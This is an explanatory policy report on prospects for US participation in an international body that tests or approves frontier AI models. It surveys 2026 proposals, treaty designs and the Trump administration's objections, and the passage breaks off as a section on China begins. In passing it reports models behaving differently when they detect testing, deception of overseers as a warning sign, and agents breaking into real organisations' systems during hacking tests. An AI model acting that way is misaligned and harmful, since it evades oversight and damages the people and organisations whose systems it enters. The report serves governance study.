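# Prospects for United States participation in an international body that vets AI models

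## What an international vetting body would do

An international vetting body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an institution of several states that sets tests for the most capable AI models, runs or checks those tests, or approves models. No existing body can require such tests of developers worldwide. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Most of the leading developers are American, so without the United States such a body would have few of the most important models to examine. The US government has so far preferred its own arrangements, including a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models. The White House finalised that framework in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary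 tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

Whether the United States would take part depends a great deal on what the body does. "Vetting" can mean sending scientists abroad to compare notes on testing, which requires a country to give up almost nothing. It can also mean letting an international board hold back a product made by one of the country's companies, which is a substantial concession.

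### Frontier models and the tests they face

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. The model learns these abilities from very large amounts of data during training, without its developer programming each one, and developers often find out what it can do only after training, or even after release.

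Testers who examine a model before release look mainly for three dangers. The first is help with cyberattacks, which they test by checking whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a practice target. The second is help with biological or chemical weapons, where the worry is that a model could enable a novice who would fail alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse based on their own tests. The third is loss of human control, in which a model operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Testers look for warning signs of this, such as a model deceiving its overseers or acting alone for long stretches.

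Some of these tests are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Others use red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the model. Neither method is conclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Benchmarks also become less useful as every model's score nears the top, and replacing them can be expensive. The head of one testing company told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

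Developers do much of this testing themselves. Many have published frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards if a model crosses some threshold of dangerous ability. Independent evaluators also test models, on terms they agree with the developer. One of them, the nonprofit METR, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors.

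Government institutes are the newest testers. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). UK AISI works by voluntary agreement, so companies can freely withdraw or restore its access to their models. This weakness became clear in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models.

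### Four functions and one imagined model

A vetting body could compare test methods, set common standards, verify compliance or approve models. Each function requires more of the body's members than the one before. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) matches a similar but longer list of functions to existing international organisations. To see how the four functions differ, suppose an American company finishes training a model called Juniper in March and wants to release it in June.

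**Comparing test methods.** If the body only compares test methods, it never tests Juniper itself. The company does, and CAISSI may too if the company agrees. The body's scientists study more general problems, such as why two teams measuring the same hacking ability get different numbers. Foreign members see methods and perhaps results for older, publicly available models. Nobody outside the United States can delay the June release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers, already does this kind of work.

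The usual comparison is with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research and issues summaries that governments approve line by line. The comparison is weakest on the evidence available. Ho and colleagues note that one climate assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while there is far less research on the risks of advanced AI, and companies hold much of the relevant data. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also observed that reliance on consensus had exposed the climate panel to pressure from governments that wanted conservative estimates of risk, and they expected the same pressure over AI.

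**Setting common standards.** The body specifies which models need testing, which tests count, how much effort testers must make and what the company must report. The company or CAISI still runs the tests on Juniper, and foreign governments see a report in an agreed format. American law determines whether the company must comply, so a standard that the United States has not adopted at home is only advice. Other members would still have some leverage, because they could refuse to admit models from countries that ignore the standards. A refusal would stop the sale of Juniper in Paris or Tokyo, but not its release in California.

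Even deciding which models to vet is difficult. Most proposals set a threshold by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10^25 operations in European Union law and was 10^26 in an order by President Biden, while those in the treaty proposals that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* range from 10^21 to 10^25. The lowest is a hundred thousand times lower than Biden's. A high threshold can also miss advanced models. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Biden's threshold would also miss Juniper if it resembled those models.

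Civil aviation offers the model for this function. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards, national authorities apply them to airlines and aircraft, and ICAO checks on the national authorities. But aviation regulators can define an acceptable level of risk. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting of AI, nuclear and aviation specialists, cites the American rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can calculate such a figure for Juniper, which is new, has no accident record and will do thousands of different jobs. Some at the meeting objected that the nuclear industry was also young when it began to discuss thresholds. That is fair, but nuclear engineers knew what a reactor would be used for. International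 standards also tend to take a long time, and a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

**Verifying compliance.** Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state or company has done what it promised. There is a case for giving this job to someone who did not write the standards. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, presents this case against an American executive order on testing, arguing that when one authority both sets the standards and judges models by them, no outside expert is in a position to catch its errors.

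Juniper's developer has promised to run the agreed tests, and the body now wants proof. Its inspectors might read the test logs, repeat a sample of the tests and confirm that the version on sale is the one that was tested. They might also look for undeclared training runs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one way to look for them without reading a company's secrets. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

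At this stage international staff would see things that the company shows to very few outsiders. They still could not stop the release, but they could report a breach, and the member states would then have to decide what to do.

Proposals for international AI vetting nearly always cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and gives states technical help. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors "can count centrifuges" and measure isotopes, whereas AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. The agency is also less powerful than its reputation suggests, because it cannot compel a sovereign state and states may decline its most intrusive inspections.

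Compute was supposed to fill the gap, because large clusters of chips are expensive and hard to hide. Belfield explicitly bases his scheme on the assumption that progress will keep requiring more compute, and he concedes that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it. Kaplan's figure suggests that this is happening. A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, so counting chips might still catch the most advanced models, though it would catch fewer of those just below them.

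**Approving models.** Approval power is legal authority to forbid the training or release of a model until its developer meets certain conditions. Under this power, the company has to submit its evidence on Juniper and wait for a decision. Reviewers see the test results and planned safeguards, and they can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if they are not satisfied. The June release may be delayed until September or never happen.

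Who employs these reviewers matters as much as what they can do. If they work for the international body, officials from other countries can block an American product. Under Belfield's milder proposal, an international agency would certify each country's system of regulation, and members would withhold advanced chips from countries that fail. An American regulator would then decide about Juniper.

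Either way, someone has to give a verdict on the model, and the tests do not yet support one. UK AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite this statement alongside a dispute over who bears the burden of proof. On one view, regulators need tests that would persuade almost anyone that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Good answers to biology questions would not be enough evidence. On the opposing view, the developer must provide evidence that the model is safe. Licensing normally follows the second view, so a strict regulator using present methods could withhold approval from Juniper indefinitely.

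The closest familiar comparison is drug licensing. An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed its trials and approved it. But a drug has a stated use, so the regulator knows what to test, whereas Juniper has no such limit. National authorities, or the EU in Europe, also license drugs for their own markets, and no agency licenses them for the whole world. The comparison therefore supports a national power to approve AI models much better than an international one.

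Unlike a drug in a warehouse, a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In the summer of 2026, a system built on OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of its hacking ability, as Tech Policy Press recounts in *AI systems are getting more powerful*. UK AISI suspended its riskiest tests until it had tightened their security after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A check only at release would come too late for incidents like these, which is one reason some proposals would require approval before training begins.

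### The first round, 2023 to 2024

The nuclear comparison became popular in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's launch. In May, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most powerful future systems would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect them and restrict their use. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported a similar agency in June. The scheme Ho and colleagues published in July was more careful, although its writers included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It left open whether an international organisation should monitor compliance at all, and why states would join.

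Governments chose lighter measures. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, they agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI and commissioned a shared scientific report. Britain also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which calls itself the first state-backed organisation of its kind. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. By August 2024, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had also set up AI safety institutes, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

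Much of this survives in some form. The scientific report reached its second edition in February 2026 and is the closest thing AI has to a climate panel, though its published list of nominating countries includes China and Britain but not the United States. The promises made in Seoul led 12 companies to publish or update frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised outside audit of whether the companies keep to them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs. The American institute has become CAISI, and the British one changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". After three years of testing, UK AISI still writes, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Nobody built the inspection agency that OpenAI's leaders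 had in mind, but in 2026 governments and companies began to propose versions of it again.

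## The proposals of 2026

In February 2026 Altman repeated his old suggestion almost unchanged, telling a summit in New Delhi that the world needed a body similar to the IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Over the summer, AI agents, which are models that act on computers with little supervision, broke into the systems of several real organisations during tests. By September, governments were making suggestions of their own. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's UN General Assembly debate, compared with only five delegations raising it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

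The proposals range from a public library of test methods to a ban on training larger models. Governments have signed only the milder ones, and the United States has not signed any.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trustworthy evaluations. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

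The wording is cautious. UN members would only "explore" creating an institution. It would "enable" verification, which could mean employing inspectors or merely agreeing on methods for national inspectors to use. Nobody would gain the power to approve models. If Juniper, the imaginary American model, proved unusually good at hacking and crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting. Unless the governments there agreed on something stronger, the release would still be a matter for American law and Juniper's developer.

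Even calling the meeting would require American help. The threshold is based on capability rather than compute, so nobody can know that a model has crossed it without testing the model or seeing someone else's results. For an unreleased American model, the company has those results, and CAISI may too. The Call also does not specify who would make testing mandatory. Only a government can require companies to test their models, and the federal testing framework in the United States is voluntary.

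Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at the launch. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day, and by 25 September there were 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The early signatories were geographically diverse and included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. But the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, had not signed. Britain, France, Japan and India had also not signed as of 22 September.

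To do everything in the Call, the United States would need to make testing compulsory, give outside evaluators access to its companies, and take part in UN talks about the institution. Only the talks involve an international body. Congress could pass a testing law, and the government could share incident reports with allies, without the country joining one.

### What four experts asked of the Security Council

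On 23 September France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Four people from outside government briefed the ambassadors: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

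Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue had no joint proposal, but all four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted quick and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn one another. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

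Delangue had particular reason to care, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, taking about 17,600 actions over five days by the company's own reconstruction. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the briefing that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics. A country like Australia, which has no leading developer of its own, might gain more from prompt incident reports than from a seat on a standards committee. But Altman's secure channels and Delangue's shared traces are in tension, because a complete record of a successful break-in can also help someone repeat it.

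Altman and Amodei both asked for common standards as well. Altman wanted them to cover how to measure a model's capabilities and assess its risks, and Amodei wanted them to cover tests for misuse and loss of control. Altman also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

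Amodei went further than Altman on verification, proposing systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check that others were keeping their commitments. This is a large request, since most of these models are American and some are his own company's. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced those weapons in a 1972 convention, so the ban would add little to their obligations. But that convention has no inspectors, and a ban on AI-assisted weapons would be just as hard to enforce unless someone examined the models.

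Bengio made the most demanding request. Stanciuc reports that he called for frontier AI licensing, which would give some authority the power of approval. That authority could be national, so licensing alone does not require an international body. Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying that they can.

Licensing is hard to reconcile with Delangue's call for wider use of open-source AI. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. A licensing authority would have to be especially careful before allowing the release of such models, and might forbid some. Delangue, however, worried that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. His company, Hugging Face, makes its money from open models, but his worry could still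 be valid.

The governments at the Security Council meeting disagreed even more. France's foreign minister urged countries to write rules together at the UN and establish a global mechanism for governing AI. Russia's representative replied that each state should decide on controls for itself, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". All three countries can veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to found a vetting body.

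### The companies' own designs

Altman had made a more detailed proposal in a July article for the Financial Times, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He wanted an international forum, led by the United States, to set accepted standards and provide impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks. It would include government representatives and independent technical experts, and would make AI available to the countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

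Altman's forum would offer access to AI as a reward for cooperation, much as the IAEA helps countries with civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections. The forum could put pressure on a country without having legal power over it, but this works best on countries that need to import AI. If Juniper's developer broke the rules, the threat of losing access to American models would mean little to a company that makes them, so Washington would have to discipline the company itself.

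Under this design, the United States would have a leading role, which is easier to win support for there than a subordinate one. In return, it would have to let other countries use valuable technology on terms agreed with them.

Amodei's views on domestic regulation also changed in 2026. Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, including bills in California, New York and Illinois. In a June essay, Amodei argued that this was no longer enough and called for mandatory testing, according to The Decoder. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, as evidence that frontier models now threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. Anthropic has also urged its rivals to pursue what Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls a regime of AI arms control. Goldstein thinks this may be imperative but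 will be difficult to achieve.

Some critics think a coalition of democracies would be too small. A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as the industry claims, governance must extend beyond the coalition. It recommends starting a UN General Assembly process on verification and giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. A body with legitimacy beyond the coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

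That would give real approval power to a body that the United States did not lead. Altman's forum would be much easier for Washington to accept, but it would give China, the other main developer, little reason to submit its models.

### The Paris declaration and Britain's G20 plan

American companies have signed the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, but their government has not. The first signatories included ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed, as did four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. Google and Meta were not on the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), although the declaration remains open to new signatories.

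The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and tools. The framework would focus on loss of control and on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories see a role for existing groups, such as the Network, which the United States helped found in 2024, in making test methods and results easier to compare. They do not plan a new institution for the framework. They also promise to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

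They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can read. The repository might hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. This would help countries that cannot afford to develop their own tests, but how much it would help depends on what counts as sensitive. A foreign government would learn little about Juniper from a repository with gaps like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Publishing the tests is also a problem because developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

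The declaration relies on national authorities for enforcement. Its signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. For an American company at home, the competent authority is American. If that authority sets no binding standard, the company can keep its promise without doing anything new. The company would have to follow European law when it sold Juniper in Europe, with or without the declaration.

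The word "recognised" may prove useful, however. An American agency could recognise a standard that foreign and American scientists wrote together, without a treaty and without giving foreign officials authority over American companies. This proposal would require the least change in Washington.

Britain did not sign the Call, and it did not sign the Paris declaration on its first day. Stanciuc reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The most plausible result is a common set of standards, since the G20 has no inspectors and no permanent staff to run a licensing system.

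The G20's advantage is its membership. The United States and China both belong, as do India, Japan and France, which were all missing from the early list for the Call. The United States would not have to join anything new. But the group works by consensus, so a single reluctant member can weaken a text until it imposes no obligations.

Britain is also working with Norway, one of the Call's founders. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share best practices in testing, and the two governments would look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations, but it suggests that parts of the Call could reach the G20 through Britain even if the United States never signs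 the Call.

### Two treaties and a deadline

Researchers have designed agreements that are much stronger than anything governments have signed. After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty." Countries would agree on a compute threshold, and a developer that wanted to train a model above it would face three kinds of audit.

Auditors would examine what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They would also examine the developer's information security, because safeguards are of little use if a thief can copy the model and remove them. Finally, they would examine the company's governance, including whether anyone there has the authority and incentive to act on a bad test result. The audits are meant to complement one another, since a model could pass every test of its behaviour and still be dangerous if its developer stored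 it carelessly.

An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because work continues unless the institutes find a reason to stop it. The institutes would therefore have to settle the dispute over whether developers must prove safety or regulators must prove danger.

The treaty would also turn the Network from a scientific group into a regulator whose foreign members could vote to stop a training run in Texas. Giving the Network this power, instead of creating a separate body, might make the United States less willing to cooperate even on the science.

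Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, start from the opposite default. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop the development of more dangerous AI until it could proceed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and restricted research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. People could keep using existing models.

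The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. That limit would rule out almost any new frontier model, including Juniper. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be legal but monitored. To enforce the limit, the coalition would track AI chips and require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to operate in a monitored facility.

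Such a small cluster could be left alone because it would need at least about two years to perform 10^24 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, so 16 of them perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 and would have to run at full speed for some 60 million seconds. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer. A cheat could connect many hidden clusters, however, so the coalition would also need to know where the chips went after they left the factory.

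The agreement restricts research as well as training because better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute. Limits on research are harder to verify, since a new algorithm can be written in a notebook and gives inspectors nothing physical to count. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been sufficient if countries had adopted it when it was written, but they concede that technical progress could undermine it and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

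The United States would give up far more under this proposal than under any of the others. American companies would have to stop their most valuable work, and foreign inspectors would need access to American data centres. In exchange, China would accept the same limits. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is, and on whether the inspectors would catch a violation in time.

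A third, looser proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), urged governments in September 2025 to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. More than 200 prominent people supported it, including ten Nobel laureates and senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. The Call for Control mentions thresholds, but the only consequence of crossing one would be a meeting.

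### The proposals compared

The table sorts the main proposals by the four functions of a vetting body. "Open" means the proposal's supporters have not settled the point or have left it to later talks.

| Proposal | Compare test methods | Set standards | Verify compliance | Approve models | Main request of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Yes | Yes | "Enable" it | No | Make testing mandatory and join UN talks |
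| Altman's forum | Yes | Yes | Open | No, but access to AI depends on following the rules | Lead the forum and share AI |
| Amodei's Security Council proposals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Let other states assess American models |
| Paris declaration | Yes | Yes | By national authorities | Left to national authorities | Adopt or recognise a standard |
| Britain's G20 plan | Open | Probably | Open | Unlikely | Agree to a common text |
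| Conditional AI safety treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by pausing development | Accept an international power to stop training |
| Agreement led by the US and China | Not the main purpose | Yes, as limits on training and research | Yes | Ban above the limit | Halt frontier development and admit inspectors |
| Red lines call | Not the main purpose | Yes, as prohibitions | Open | Open | Agree to binding limits |

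Nobody has said much about money, and the Call for Control does not mention it. The cost would vary enormously with the body's function. Comparing test methods mostly takes the time of scientists whom governments already employ, while tracking the world's AI chips would take a large inspectorate. If members paid according to the size of their economies, as they broadly do at the UN, the United States would pay the most. The body could instead charge developers, as the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies for reviewing their products. American companies would then pay most of the fees, and the body's income would depend on the companies whose models it examined.

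## The administration's case against any global body

The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI at one international meeting after another since February 2025. Its officials argue that international rules would slow growth, end the American lead over China, put American companies under institutions that Americans do not control, and help other countries less than buying American technology would. Because American officials have used "global governance" to mean everything from UN discussions to worldwide regulation, their actual refusals are a better guide to what the administration will not accept.

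### Refusals from Paris to New York

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement, according to Stan in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser said Vance had wanted to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

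Kratsios delivered the same message to the UN Security Council in September 2025. He said that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI and would work with like-minded countries instead, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, describes the speech as a firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy.

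The next refusal came in February 2026, when the United States voted against appointing the 40 members of a UN scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on governing AI. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee.

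The panel has no power over any company. It publishes an annual report on existing research, a more limited task than comparing test methods. The American delegate still called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". But she said her government objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which leaves some room for a different design.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, was a little more flexible. He told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he also described discussions about coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not decided where those discussions would lead, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees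 value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

On 25 June Helberg presented an alternative to global governance at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. His Declaration on AI Opportunity urges governments to treat AI mainly as a source of growth. At the same summit the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, dismissed the "myth of AI global governance" through the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports both speeches.

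Before the United States hosted G20 technology ministers in North Carolina in September, a White House official said that Washington would press them not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Stan points out that the Americans wanted to prevent the creation of anything that could write rules, and were not offering rules of their own. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety, but the ministers still adopted a consensus statement on AI and other technologies, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026).

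On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Kratsios repeated Trump's wording at the Security Council the next day, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026). He added that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure, as Borenstein and Peltz report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026).

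Who leads an international group and who belongs to it seem to matter to the administration at least as much as what the group can do. The administration voted against the UN panel's members and asked the G20 to create nothing, but was willing to launch a joint declaration with free-market partners under its own leadership. Neither the UN panel nor the G20 can compel anyone to do anything, so a dislike of giving international bodies power cannot fully explain these refusals. The administration might consider an American-led group of allies even if it would not consider a weaker UN body, although a group that promotes AI is much easier to accept than one that tests American models.

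### "Globalist" or "robust"

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on whether he then opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a longer account, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), uses the Turkish word for "globalist". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead, and the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also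 uses "robust".

Opposing "globalist" regulation is a different policy from opposing "robust" regulation. The first leaves the United States free to regulate its own companies as strictly as it likes. The second would rule out strict rules of any kind, including American laws, but taken literally it would allow light international rules.

"Globalist" is more likely. Trump had used the word about AI at the UN two months earlier, Kratsios had repeated it, and the audience in Shenzhen was largely foreign leaders. The two words also sound similar, and a pool reporter taking quick notes for other journalists could mistake one for the other. Only a recording or a full transcript could settle the matter, so the remark is poor evidence about Trump's domestic policy.

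### Growth

The first argument serves the administration's economic priority of getting businesses and governments to use AI quickly. Kratsios made it most fully in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that policy focused on "speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The point about established companies is serious, because a start-up cannot afford the large compliance department that OpenAI can.

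Kratsios's evidence is mostly about the size of the American industry. Its four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, three times what he said it cost to put Americans on the Moon. He also cited nuclear power as a warning, because fear had left it undeveloped for decades. Helberg instead pointed to Europe. According to Nextgov, he said in Brussels in April that regulation was driving American companies away and that Europe was falling behind in technology and would need years to catch up.

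None of this shows how much an international testing body would burden AI companies. The $700 billion is evidence that the industry is thriving under light rules, but a round of tests would cost a tiny fraction of that. Delay would hurt a company more than the expense. If Juniper had to wait from June to September for approval, a competitor could take its customers. Europe's AI law covers many uses of AI besides frontier models, so its effects are weak evidence of what a narrower system of tests would do.

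The nuclear comparison is also a stronger argument against some functions of a global body than others. South Korea built a large nuclear industry while the IAEA inspected its sites, so international verification need not stop an industry from growing. A licensing authority that demanded proof of safety could do much more damage.

At the Security Council, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He said countries had to regulate AI, as they had regulated nuclear power, to get the most out of it and avoid the worst. Kratsios partly agrees about regulation at home. In New Delhi he said that a lack of public trust was one of the two main limits on American adoption of AI, and that earning trust would take some regulation.

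The other limit he named was uncertainty about the rules, which an international body might even reduce. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants a single set of global standards, which could spare companies from meeting different requirements in dozens of countries. That would work only if governments accepted the common tests in place of their own. Otherwise, companies would have one more set of rules to follow.

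Accidents can also slow growth. During the week of the North Carolina meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. The administration's argument would be stronger if it compared the cost of testing with the cost of the attacks that testing might prevent.

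### The lead over China

American officials also want the United States to stay ahead of China, for military as well as commercial reasons. They object to a global body because of who would write its rules and whom those rules would slow down.

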